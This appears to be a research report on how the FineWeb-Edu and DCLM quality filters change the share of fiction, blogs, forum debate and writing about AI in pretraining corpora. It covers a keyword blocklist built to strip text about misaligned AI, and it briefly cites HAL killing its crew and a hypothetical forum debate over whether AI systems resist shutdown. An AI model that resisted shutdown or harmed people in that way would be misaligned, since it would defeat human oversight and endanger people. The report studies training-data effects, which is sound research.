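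If the literature topic includes fiction, FineWeb-Edu favors criticism more strongly than the table shows. Suppose a third of the topic's text is fiction and the filter keeps 10% of it, as it does for creative writing in general. The filter would then have to keep about 22% of the rest to reach 18% for the whole topic.

The robot story from the earlier example would count as creative writing, and a study guide to it would probably count as a tutorial or a knowledge article. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps 28% of tutorials and 63% of knowledge articles, roughly three to six times its rate for creative writing. DCLM's filter keeps 21% of tutorials and 29% of knowledge articles, but 43% of creative writing. Based on these averages, the guide is more likely than the story to reach a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, and less likely to reach one trained on DCLM.

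The audit doesn't count stories about AI separately, so their treatment has to be inferred from that of fiction in general, and the inference could be wrong in either direction. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours scientific subjects, so a story full of circuits and experiments might score higher than the average story. With DCLM's classifier, a terse story set on a spaceship might score lower than average.

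Removing a story also doesn't remove its plot from the corpus. A study guide to *2001: A Space Odyssey* states in one sentence that HAL killed most of the crew, while the novel has pages of HAL's reasoning leading up to that decision. If a model's dispositions come mainly from repeated claims about what AIs do, the guide could matter as much as the novel. The novel should matter more if those dispositions come from practice at predicting an AI character's next thought or action. Counting pages in the corpus can't show which is true.

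### Writing in the first person

Personal blogs are the largest format in the pool and remain so after either filter, though in FineWeb-Edu's selection they are only slightly ahead of knowledge articles. FineWeb-Edu therefore still contains a lot of first-person writing.

What those people write about is less certain. WebOrganizer counts a page as a personal blog if an individual wrote it, typically about their own experiences and opinions, so the category includes both a gardener explaining soil acidity and someone describing a divorce. FineWeb-Edu's classifier probably scores the gardener's page higher. It gave a very low score to the tea review in the rewriting test, and its filter keeps only about 4% of text on social life, which covers family, friends and relationships.

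The filters remove other first-person formats at much higher rates. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes almost all user reviews and personal "about" pages, and DCLM's removes at least 90% of each. "About" pages are a particularly direct form of self-description, since writers use them to say who they are and often what they care about. But they are a small category, and many are probably too short or formulaic to teach a model much.

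Both filters favour nonfiction writing, a format that includes professional writers' memoirs, so a published author's account of their life may be more likely to pass than an amateur's. The filters could still keep memoirs at a different rate from the average for that format.

### How much narrative is in a page?

Format labels are a crude way to look for narrative. A blog post can tell a story or list ten tips, and a news report can describe a fight without showing what anyone involved was thinking. Johnson and colleagues measured narrative more directly, with 12 features in three groups:

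- Five features describe agency: emotion, thought, conflict, change in a character's condition, and focalization, which is how far the text presents events through one character's perspective.
- Four describe setting: concreteness, sensory detail, and how firmly the text places the reader in a time and in a location.
- Three describe events: how many there are per token, how often neighbouring events follow one another in time, and how often one causes or enables the next.

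The agency and setting features have ratings from 1 to 5, and the event features are rates or proportions.

The team cut Dolma documents into passages of three sentences and rated 400 of them by hand. One author did most of the rating, and two other people rated part of the set as a check. The large language model Gemma then labelled 25,000 passages, and the team trained two small models to reproduce its labels. The small models then labelled about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

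The small models did reasonably well on 200 passages that people had rated. Their agency and setting ratings were off by 0.57 points on average. Their agreement with the human ratings was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the human raters agreed with each other at 0.75 on agency and 0.69 on setting. Focalization, the feature most relevant to a character's inner life, had the highest agreement at 0.78. Sensory detail had the lowest, at about 0.52.

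Most of the text depicted very little agency. Average ratings for all five agency features were close to 1, the bottom of the scale, even though the team had collected extra narrative. They had selected three-quarters of the passages from text that a classifier judged to be probable narrative. Ratings for setting varied more, because dates and place names are common in all kinds of writing.

The kind of narrative also varied by source, topic and format:

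| Grouping | Rich in inner perspective | Low in inner perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reddit, Project Gutenberg's old books | Wikipedia |
| Topic | Social life, literature | History, crime and law |
| Format | Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews, comment sections | Tutorials |

A corpus can describe many events and still be low in focalization, meaning that few of its passages are told from inside a character's head. Text about crime and law scored high on conflict, and Wikipedia and text on history placed events firmly in time. In general, passages that gave access to someone's thoughts and feelings tended to be slightly weaker on time and place.

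Johnson and colleagues did not test any quality filter, and because they oversampled, their results can't show what share of Dolma is narrative. But the audit used the same format labels, so the two sets of findings can be combined. The four formats that Johnson and colleagues found rich in inner perspective make up 35% of the audited pool, 22% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 45% of DCLM's. By this rough measure, a model trained on DCLM's selection reads about twice as much text from these formats as one trained on FineWeb-Edu's.

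Those totals could mislead if a filter picks unusual pages within each format. This is a real risk because the spread of narrative features within a format averaged 0.89 times the spread across all the documents. The ratio was 1.01 for creative writing, making it as varied as the whole collection, but only 0.31 for technical documentation. DCLM's filter could keep 43% of creative writing and still discard most stories with a particular kind of narrator. Running the small models on pages before and after each filter would show whether this happens.

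### What earlier filters did to personal writing

In *AboutMe*, which came out before either corpus, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing is removed by quality filters. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used that page to find out who ran each site. They then tested a randomly chosen page from the same site against ten filters, six for quality and four for whether the text was English. Most of the quality filters measured how closely a page resembled Wikipedia, books, or pages linked from Wikipedia or by Reddit users.

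A copy of GPT-3's quality classifier, set to keep the top 10% of all pages, kept 24% of pages from sites about writing and books and 34% of pages from people who called themselves essayists. Ordinary bloggers' pages scored lower. When Lucy and colleagues used the same classifier to discard only the lowest-scoring 10%, it discarded 16% of pages from a cluster of sites whose most typical words were "blog" and "like". A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone discarded about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama".

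A set of simple rules, by contrast, removed fewer pages from the bloggers' cluster than from almost any other. This suggests that the pages were readable enough as English, and that the classifiers rejected them because they did not resemble the reference texts.

The filters generally favoured individuals' sites over organisations' sites, partly because so many organisations' pages were short product descriptions. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. For nearly all the filters, the difference remained when the researchers compared sites on the same topic.

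The newer filters don't all follow this pattern. In the WebOrganizer audit, FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps about an eighth of the text on organisations' "about" pages but only 2% to 3% of the text on personal ones. DCLM's filter slightly favours personal "about" pages, keeping 5% of their text compared with 3% for organisations, and it raises the share of personal blogs. The comparison with Lucy and colleagues' results is loose because they used "about" pages only to identify a site's owner and scored a different page. Even so, the increase in blogs makes sense because Reddit answers are closer to a blogger's ordinary prose than Wikipedia is.

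*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that most automated filters are more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than text in African American Language. This is especially relevant to first-person writing, where people often use the language they speak at home. A filter could keep the same number of personal stories but from a narrower range of people.

### Do the resulting models handle characters differently?

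The closest evidence comes from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. Wettig and colleagues' model trained on random pages from the pool scored 49.9%, compared with 47.9% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection and 50.7% for the one trained on DCLM's. The models ranked in the same order on HellaSwag, where the one trained on DCLM's selection scored 59.0%.

These differences are consistent with the idea that stories and blogs help a model understand people. Myntti and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on one kind of text at a time. Their narrative model did well on Social IQa and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a pronoun refers to, but it barely beat guessing on the harder ARC science questions. Their narrative category is mostly news and blogs and doesn't focus on fiction. A model trained only on news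 did worse on Social IQa, so the blogs may explain the narrative model's higher score.

However, another of Wettig and colleagues' models is evidence against a simple link with fiction. They trained it on a mix of formats chosen to improve MMLU, in which creative writing made up only 0.4% of the text. It scored 50.6% on Social IQa, almost the same as the model trained on DCLM's selection. Personal blogs made up 26.4% of that mix, a larger share than in the pool, so blogs again seem a more likely explanation than stories. The gaps could also be due to chance, because they are only a point or two and Social IQa scores barely rise during training at this scale.

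In all of these tests, a model chooses between answers, which is very different from writing a character. Yet people often use chatbots to write fiction. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to sort 573,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that 34% included a request for fiction, broadly defined.

Pretraining may affect how such stories turn out. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that language models are much less surprising, word by word, than professional authors. Base models already showed this gap, at a ratio of 2.1 to 2.3, and the paper suggests that training mostly on expository web text is one cause. This is a conjecture, since the paper doesn't compare models trained on different corpora. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation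 and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the effect of pretraining on narrative among the questions for future research.

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM would make a good test of the conjecture that training on expository text makes a model's stories more predictable. If the conjecture is right, a base model trained on FineWeb-Edu should write more predictable stories than an otherwise identical model trained on DCLM.

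## Forum argument and Reddit discussion after filtering

DCLM's filter raises the share of both online discussion and fiction, while FineWeb-Edu's lowers both. In the pool that Wettig and colleagues audited, comment sections make up 8.3% of the text. Their share falls to 4.4% in FineWeb-Edu's selection and rises to 12.4% in DCLM's, where they are the second most common format after personal blogs. Question-and-answer forums such as Quora and Stack Exchange are a separate, much rarer format, and both filters raise their share.

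The table adds two related formats for comparison. The retention rates are again rough for the smaller categories.

| Format | Share of pool | Share after FineWeb-Edu's filter | Share after DCLM's filter | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 22–23% | 48% |
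| FAQ pages | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 20% | 36% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 11–12% | 7% |

The two forum formats together make up 9.1% of the pool, 5.6% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 15% of DCLM's. Training on DCLM's selection therefore exposes a model to nearly three times as much forum text as training on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu's.

Both filters also shift the balance from comment sections toward question-and-answer forums. The pool has about ten tokens from comment sections for every token from a question-and-answer forum, compared with fewer than five in DCLM's selection and fewer than four in FineWeb-Edu's.

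### Why the filters treat forums differently

DCLM's classifier learned from popular answers on Reddit's ELI5 forum, so its high scores for forum pages are unsurprising. It probably ranks question-and-answer pages above casual comments because its ranking depends on how common a type of page is among its positive examples relative to the web. Question-and-answer pages are typical of those examples and very rare on the web, while casual comments are ten times as common on the web, which lowers their ratio.

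The other two rows suggest that the question-and-answer form itself matters. DCLM's filter keeps more than a third of the text on FAQ pages, even though they aren't conversations. It keeps only 7% of text in the customer support format, which includes troubleshooting guides. This is weak evidence, because the two formats may also differ in subject and tone.

A page doesn't have to look much like an ELI5 answer to pass. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives DCLM's cutoff as 0.01811, a probability of under 2%, which means a page passes if the numbers the classifier assigns to its words and word pairs average about −4 or more. As an invented example, suppose the text of a good answer averages 2 and the banter around it averages −6. A thread that is one-quarter answer and three-quarters banter would then average −4 and just about pass, so one thorough answer can bring a lot of chatter into the corpus.

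FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores only the first 512 tokens of a page, which on a long forum page cover the opening post and perhaps a few replies. A page that opens with a clear post about tides could therefore pass the filter even if the replies are a quarrel, and a careful debate that starts from a one-line joke would probably be removed. The rubric also helps explain why question-and-answer forums do better than comment sections. A page that answers a question is more likely to introduce a concept, though neither kind of page looks like a textbook chapter.

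### Explanation and argument

People go to ELI5 for explanations, and its users vote for the answers they find clearest. A debate is a different kind of text. Suppose someone on a forum claims that any capable AI system will resist being switched off. A second person objects that a system trained to accept shutdown would have no reason to resist. The first person concedes this and narrows the claim to systems trained only to pursue a goal. A third person replies that training a system to accept shutdown might not work as intended.

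An ELI5 answer could state the narrower claim well in a paragraph. A reader would learn what the first person ended up believing, but not that anyone had disagreed with them or what changed their mind.

Debates also train a language model to predict what an opponent would say, because the next comment may deny the last one. In an explanation, the next sentence usually builds on the last one in the same voice. Although no experiment has tested this, a filter that kept explanations and dropped debates could affect a model's dispositions, even while raising the share of forum text, if those dispositions depend partly on whether the model has seen claims about AI challenged.

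The audit can't show which kind of discussion survives filtering, because Wettig and colleagues put comment sections and discussion forums in one category. Their label covers any page with multiple posts or comments, from a long philosophical dispute to thank-you comments under a recipe. DCLM's 22% could be mostly car repair advice.

It is hard to guess how DCLM's classifier would score a debate. Online arguments resemble ELI5 posts in that people address each other as "you", write informally and give reasons. But the DCLM team built its ELI5 examples from questions and their highest-voted answers, so they probably contain few objections from further down the thread. A phrase such as "I disagree" would raise a page's score if it is more common in the positive examples than on ordinary web pages, and lower it if it is less common. Anyone with the released classifier file could check this by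 looking up a few dozen such phrases.

### Has anyone scored debates directly?

No published audit seems to have run either classifier on a set of debates or on LessWrong posts. The averages for whole formats give only a rough estimate, which depends heavily on a guess about how WebOrganizer would label the posts. It would probably label a LessWrong essay as a personal blog, as a comment section if the discussion below it was long enough to dominate the page, or as academic writing if it read like a research paper. Across those three formats, the average retention rate ranges from 8% to 54% for FineWeb-Edu's filter and from 17% to 27% for DCLM's.

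A researcher could get a better answer from existing data. *Essential-Web v1.0* covers 23.6 billion documents and gives each one's DCLM score, along with labels for its format and depth of reasoning. The researcher could group the comment sections by depth of reasoning and count how many in each group pass DCLM's cutoff. The Essential-Web team combines the same labels in its own subsets. One of its code collections accepts comment sections that show at least basic reasoning and pass the cutoff, while its medical collection accepts question-and-answer forums but no comment sections. A proper study would also need a label for pages where people dispute each other's claims, because depth of reasoning doesn't measure disagreement.

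*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* argues more generally that filters favouring educational or question-and-answer text push out other kinds. In its experiment, a model trained on the 40% of web pages that DCLM's classifier ranked highest predicted code worse than a model trained on pages chosen for their variety, but better than one trained on random pages. This is weak evidence that the filter harms code prediction, and it isn't evidence about how the filter affects debate.

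### Forum pages that never reach the classifier

The rates above cover only text that reached a classifier. Three earlier steps can remove forum text, and they affected the two corpora differently.

The first is a list of blocked web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the corpus whose cleaning rules DCLM later borrowed. That corpus deliberately excludes Reddit, Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow and Hacker News (a discussion site popular with programmers), among other sites. As with Wikipedia and GitHub, they were left out so that developers could add curated copies separately.

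Wettig and colleagues say that skipping this step is one difference between their pool and DCLM's, so the DCLM team presumably applied it. If so, DCLM's classifier was trained to recognize good pages partly on text from Reddit, but never scored Reddit's own pages.

This also means the audit probably overstates how much forum text is in the released DCLM corpus, since Reddit and Stack Exchange are among WebOrganizer's examples of the two formats. Copies of their threads on other sites could still get in. LessWrong wasn't a standard part of the curated collections, so the reason for the list wouldn't apply to it.

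Developers can add the missing sites back, but *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, gives them a reason not to. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, research papers and code, the average score on their Core tests fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same addition had improved results for three weaker web corpora. The added text didn't include Reddit.

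FineWeb-Edu seems to have escaped this loss, because Penedo and colleagues describe FineWeb's blocklist only as a list of adult sites.

The second step is the crawl. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may copy, to disallow nearly all crawlers. This came too late to affect either original corpus. DCLM's pool contains Common Crawl data from before 2023, and the 96 snapshots Hugging Face used for FineWeb, which start in 2013, also predate the change. Anyone who runs the same classifiers on a newer crawl should expect much less Reddit in it.

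The change can also affect old data. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led project that reused FineWeb-Edu but dropped every page whose site refused Common Crawl's robot as of July 2024. Under that rule, a site that began refusing the robot in 2024 loses even pages collected years earlier. The project also dropped sites with no robots.txt file, which may have removed some small hobby forums whose owners never wrote one.

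The third step is text extraction. Programs that extract the main text from a web page are usually designed around the article, with readers' comments treated as secondary. This works for a newspaper but not for a forum, where the comments are the content. FineWeb used Trafilatura for this step, and DCLM used resiliparse.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes Trafilatura as designed to capture comments, lists and tables, unlike an older program that looks mainly for full English sentences. But Trafilatura's documentation shows how to turn comments off and suggests doing so to save time. Hugging Face has published its processing scripts, which record the setting it used. If comments were off, FineWeb-Edu could contain essays from a site like LessWrong without the objections readers posted underneath. The audit wouldn't reveal this, because Wettig and colleagues applied both filters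 to text extracted with resiliparse.

Benchmarks wouldn't have revealed it either. The DCLM team got similar Core scores with resiliparse (24.1) and Trafilatura (24.5), and chose resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast.

Some layout rules also affect forums. FineWeb's rule against pages with mostly short lines would remove many threads made up of usernames and one-word replies. RefinedWeb's rules delete lines such as "3 likes" and discard the whole page if the deletions remove more than 5% of it. Both filters are much less likely to discard a thread of long comments than a thread of short ones, so serious debate may remain.

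### What the benchmarks measure

The most direct comparison of the two released corpora comes from Ben Allal and colleagues. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each, and two more on mixtures:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
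| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

FineWeb-Edu leads on the three tests of school and academic knowledge, and DCLM leads on the three tests of common sense. Differences of about a point may be chance, because the mixture in the last column scored below both corpora on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, and there is no obvious reason why mixing them should lower the scores. The gaps of about four points each on ARC and CommonsenseQA are more convincing.

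Even FineWeb-Edu's lead on MMLU doesn't hold in every comparison. When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens, DCLM scored 50.8% and FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Their models were larger and they used different evaluation software, and either difference could explain the reversal.

The audit offers little evidence that DCLM's lead on commonsense questions comes from its conversations. The best mix of formats that Wettig and colleagues found for HellaSwag contained less text from comment sections (4.8%) and question-and-answer forums (0.5%) than the pool did. The best mix for MMLU tripled the share of question-and-answer forums and left comment sections almost unchanged. More forum text by itself also seems to have done very little for average scores. When the team copied only DCLM's format shares, including the 12.4% for comment sections, the resulting model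 averaged 52.0% across nine tests, 0.4 points above a model trained on random pages from the pool and 3.1 points below one trained on the pages that DCLM's classifier had chosen.

None of these tests would detect a shortage of disagreement in the training text. They use multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, so they don't cover disputes that have no agreed answer, such as whether AI systems will resist shutdown. A model could do well on all six tests without having read an exchange in which someone changed their mind.

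The training set-up may also hide some of the effect. Ben Allal and colleagues trained their test models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words. A long thread would be split across several sequences, so replies would often appear without the comments they answer.

In a perplexity test by Penedo and colleagues, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting Reddit text than the one trained on FineWeb. This is the closest thing to a relevant measurement, but it covered Reddit in general and didn't include DCLM. A better test would use threads that neither model had seen, and measure how much more accurately each model predicts a reply when given the comment it answers. A model that had learned from a lot of argument should improve more when given that comment.

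## How much writing about AI survives, and in which genres

A forum thread about AI gets the same format label as one about car repair. The most direct count of AI text in either corpus comes from Tice and colleagues, who ran a keyword blocklist over DCLM to train a comparison model on data with most of the writing about AI removed. The list flagged 9.30% of their 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, or about 46 billion tokens. It also flagged 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter second stage with longer and higher-quality documents. Nearly half of the midtraining text came from another corpus, ClimbMix, so the second figure doesn't describe DCLM alone.

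### How the blocklist works

The blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories. One term from any of the first four categories in the table flags a page. Otherwise, a page is flagged only if it contains both a term for an intelligent entity and a term from one of the last four categories.

| Category | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet |
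| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research |
| AI labs | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | extinction |

The program searches the full text of each page and ignores capitalization. The two terms don't have to be near each other, so a review of a robot vacuum cleaner could match if it mentions a dangerous staircase ten paragraphs later.

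To develop the list, the team labelled 529 documents, mostly DCLM pages containing science-fiction terms, LessWrong articles, and texts from a collection of AI safety literature. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed AI systems behaving well. The other 230 depicted misaligned AI or, more broadly, any intelligent non-human in conflict with people. The team wanted the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training text.

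The 9.30% partly reflects that ceiling. A team with a 5% ceiling would have needed a narrower list and reported a smaller number for the same corpus. The list caught all 230 documents, but this is weak evidence of how well it works on other pages, because the team designed and tested the list on the same documents.

### Why 9.3% is too high

Tice and colleagues deliberately accepted false positives to miss as little text about AI as possible. This made sense for their experiment, which needed a corpus with almost no such text, but it makes their count a poor estimate of how much DCLM contains.

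Some of their 20 most common triggers could cause false alarms. One is "transformers", which can also be electrical equipment or toys. Two others are the pairs "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk". The team probably had machine intelligence in mind, but in medical writing agents are often drugs and MI usually stands for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. An article on which agents lower the risk of a second MI would match both pairs. This may be one reason that biology and ecology are among the main subjects of the flagged pages.

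The audit by Wettig and colleagues provides a rough check on the figure of 9.3% for AI's share of DCLM. In that audit, all of science and technology made up 8.4% of the text that DCLM's classifier selected. AI's share could be larger than that, since some pages on AI count as politics, entertainment or software, but this is hard to believe.

Reading a random sample of flagged pages would give a better estimate. If 40 of 200 pages were about AI, for example, the flagged AI text would make up about 1.9% of the corpus.

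The blocklist also misses some pages. A story about a robot raising a child features an intelligent entity but may contain none of the negative terms. The list is therefore better at finding hostile machines than friendly ones, and its count doesn't measure the balance between the two.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses a much stricter search, counting exact phrases in two other pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma. In Dolma, "I am an AI" appears 0.69 times per billion tokens and "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times. At those rates, 500 billion tokens would contain about 345 examples of the first phrase and 140 of the second. In an instruction-tuning dataset of example conversations, "as an AI language model" appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens. The paper concludes that pretraining text depicts machines that speak, whereas post-training text is a machine's own speech.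 If DCLM is similar, nearly all its writing about AI is by people describing AI or inventing a voice for it.

### What kinds of pages the blocklist found

Tice and colleagues describe the flagged pages as technical documents, articles and online essays, mainly on science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government topics. Most triggered the rule that pairs an intelligent entity with a negative term. General AI terms were the next most common reason for flagging.

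The paper's three examples from the midtraining data are a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the military's use of AI, an article on six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid, and a podcast transcript that mentions "genocidal conflict". The paper presents this as conflict between humans and AIs, but the sentence in the transcript is about a hypothetical second species as intelligent as humans.

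These examples show that news, opinion and interviews about AI can all pass a quality filter. The team didn't count the flagged pages by genre, so the examples don't show how common each genre is.

### Why the count can't show what the filter did

The team ran the blocklist on DCLM after its classifier had discarded nine-tenths of the pool. Measuring the classifier's effect would require running the same list on the pool before filtering, which no one seems to have done.

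It is impossible to tell from the 9.30% whether the classifier raised or lowered the share of flagged text without knowing what share of the pool the list would have flagged. If that share was 4.65%, the classifier doubled it and kept about 20% of the flagged text. If it was 18.6%, the classifier halved it and kept about 5% of the flagged text.

Even comparing with the same count from before filtering could mislead, because some flagged pages aren't about AI. DCLM's classifier roughly doubles the share of science and technology and slightly raises the share of health. The flagged share could therefore rise because pages about electrical transformers and heart attacks make up more of the corpus, even if the share of writing about AI stays the same.

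FineWeb-Edu doesn't have even this one-sided count. No published study seems to have used either classifier to score pages about AI by genre, so the best available evidence is how the two filters treat topics and formats in general.

### Four kinds of writing about AI

The amplification factors in this table are for each format as a whole. "Up" means that pages about AI in that format probably make up a larger share of the filtered text than of the pool, and "down" means they probably make up a smaller share.

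| Page about AI | Format factor, FineWeb-Edu | Format factor, DCLM | Likely direction, FineWeb-Edu | Likely direction, DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 3.6 | 1.8 | Up | Up |
| News report | 0.7 | 0.4 | Down, except for science news | Down |
| Forum thread | 0.5 | 1.5 | Down | Up |
| Short story | 0.7 | 2.9 | Down | Up |

The safest of these predictions is that the filters favor research papers, because both the topic and the format support it. Both filters amplify science and technology and software development, the two likely topic labels for a paper on AI. The prediction could still be wrong for FineWeb-Edu, because its rubric is meant to keep technical abstracts from scoring high, and the abstract may be most of what its classifier reads. It could be wrong for DCLM if papers on AI use much more notation and jargon than the average academic page. Papers that exist only as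 PDFs are a separate problem, since both projects extracted their text from web pages.

For news, the topic matters more. A report on a new AI company would probably count as finance and business, which has a factor of 0.5 under FineWeb-Edu's filter and 0.8 under DCLM's. The factors for news are also below 1, so both filters probably reduce such reports. A report explaining how a neural network learns would count as science, and FineWeb-Edu's strong preference for science could easily outweigh its mild bias against news. DCLM's bias against news is stronger, so its filter is more likely to reduce than amplify AI news, even when the topic is science. Political coverage of AI may be an exception, because DCLM's filter amplifies politics by a factor of 1.6.

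A forum thread on AI could do better than predicted under FineWeb-Edu's filter if it opens with a clear explanation. It could do worse than predicted under DCLM's if it is mostly objections and in-jokes. DCLM's site blocklist probably also removed many threads before scoring.

Stories are the least certain case. FineWeb-Edu's filter strongly favours science but cuts text on social life, so much depends on the story's topic. DCLM's factor of 2.9 is the highest in its column, but it averages all creative writing, and stories about AI could be an exception.

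If all these guesses are right, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu learns about AI more from papers and less from stories and forum threads than a model trained on unfiltered web text would. A model trained on DCLM learns more from papers, stories and forum threads, and less from news.

### What the crawl dates leave out

Comparing the two released corpora directly wouldn't show how much writing about AI each filter keeps, because the corpora cover different years. Li and colleagues built DCLM from crawls made before 2023. The last of these ran from 26 November to 10 December 2022, according to Common Crawl's *November/December 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the crawler ran for only about ten days after the release. Of the 3.35 billion pages it collected, 1.2 billion were at addresses Common Crawl had never visited.

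DCLM therefore lacks almost all of the public discussion that followed ChatGPT, including the reaction to GPT-4 and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Most of its writing about AI dates from when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

The first release of FineWeb-Edu, in June 2024, covers 2013 to about March 2024, so it includes more than a year of that discussion. Hugging Face has since added later crawls, and version 1.4.0, released in July 2025, goes up to June 2025. Unless researchers say which version they used, readers can't tell whether their data includes those additional 15 months of writing about AI. Even version 1.4.0 misses later crawls, such as the 2.29 billion pages collected in November 2025 (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*).

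Between September 2022 and October 2023, a configuration error also led Common Crawl to exclude sites under some two-part country endings (endings of the same form as .co.uk). For some countries, FineWeb-Edu may therefore have less discussion from the year after ChatGPT's release than its dates suggest.

Differences in when pages were published could distort a comparison between corpora. Suppose pages about AI make up 1% of the web before 2023 and 3% afterwards, and both classifiers keep them at the same rate as other pages. A corpus with only older pages would have 1% about AI. A corpus with a fifth of its pages from the later period would have 1.4%, or 40% more. Someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the second classifier keeps pages about AI at a higher rate.

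### How to measure it

A fair test would score the same pages with both classifiers. Every page in Wettig and colleagues' pool already has both quality scores, a topic and a format. The main thing missing is a label showing whether the page is about AI. The pool is drawn from DCLM's, so both classifiers would be compared on pages from the same dates.

Keyword search is necessary because a random sample would contain very few AI pages in some genres. Creative writing is 1.9% of the pool's text. If stories made up a similar share of pages and one story in 50 featured an AI, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain about four of them.

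A keyword search alone would return too many pages that aren't about AI, so a second step should check each match. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) does this for companies' annual reports. It searches for specific AI terms, doesn't accept general ones such as "automation" on their own, and then removes passages that don't explicitly concern AI. Fiction needs a looser version, because a story may give a ship's computer a name and never call it an AI. Researchers should also read some stories that contain no keywords, to estimate how many stories about AI the search missed.

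Human readers could then check the genre labels. Suppose they ended up with 400 pages in each of the four genres, chosen at random from the AI pages in that genre, with no more than a few from any one site. For each filter, they would count how many pages scored above the cutoff. If a share p of n pages passes, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the retention rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

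The counts below are invented. The cutoffs are those that kept 15% of the text in the audit.

| AI pages (400 of each) | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's filter | 95% interval | Kept by DCLM's filter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 200 (50%) | 45–55% | 120 (30%) | 26–34% |
| News reports | 60 (15%) | 12–18% | 32 (8%) | 5–11% |
| Forum threads | 40 (10%) | 7–13% | 100 (25%) | 21–29% |
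| Short stories | 32 (8%) | 5–11% | 140 (35%) | 30–40% |

These results give some confidence that DCLM's filter keeps more AI stories than FineWeb-Edu's does. They don't show whether FineWeb-Edu's filter favours or disfavours AI news, because the interval for AI news includes the average rate of 15%.

DCLM's filter kept about 43% of all creative writing in the audit, which is above the interval for AI stories in the table. That would suggest that something about AI stories lowers their scores. A smaller sample couldn't support this conclusion. If 18 of only 50 stories passed, the interval would run from 23% to 49%, which includes 43%. The audit's 43% is also a share of tokens, while the table counts pages, so a proper comparison would score a matching sample of stories without AI.

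The final step is to combine the retention rates with how common each genre is before filtering. Suppose half of the AI pages in the pool are news reports, 30% are forum threads, and research papers and stories are 10% each:

| Genre | Share of AI pages before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 10% | 31% | 17% |
| News reports | 50% | 46% | 22% |
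| Forum threads | 30% | 18% | 42% |
| Short stories | 10% | 5% | 19% |

In this example, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters keep similar shares of AI pages overall (16% and 18%), but stories make up almost four times as large a share of the AI pages in DCLM's selection as in FineWeb-Edu's. A total such as 9.30% would not show this difference, even if every flagged page were about AI.

Covering the discussion since ChatGPT would require repeating the same procedure on newer pages. The collection in *Essential-Web v1.0*, which includes DCLM scores and format labels, could help with a larger study of DCLM's filter. It also has subject codes modelled on the Dewey library system, which are as specific as algebra, according to *Unlocking Latent Value*. Those codes might locate technical pages about AI quickly, but the study would still need the keyword search because a robot story or a report on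 an AI company could be filed under another subject.

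## Do quality filters remove toxic text?

The two filters treat adult content, one of WebOrganizer's topics, very differently. It makes up 1.1% of the pool that Wettig and colleagues audited, 0.0% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 1.3% of DCLM's. DCLM's filter keeps roughly 18% of the pool's 2.2 billion tokens of adult text, slightly more than the 15% it keeps of the pool overall. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps less than 1%, but a few million tokens may remain because the 0.0% figure is rounded.

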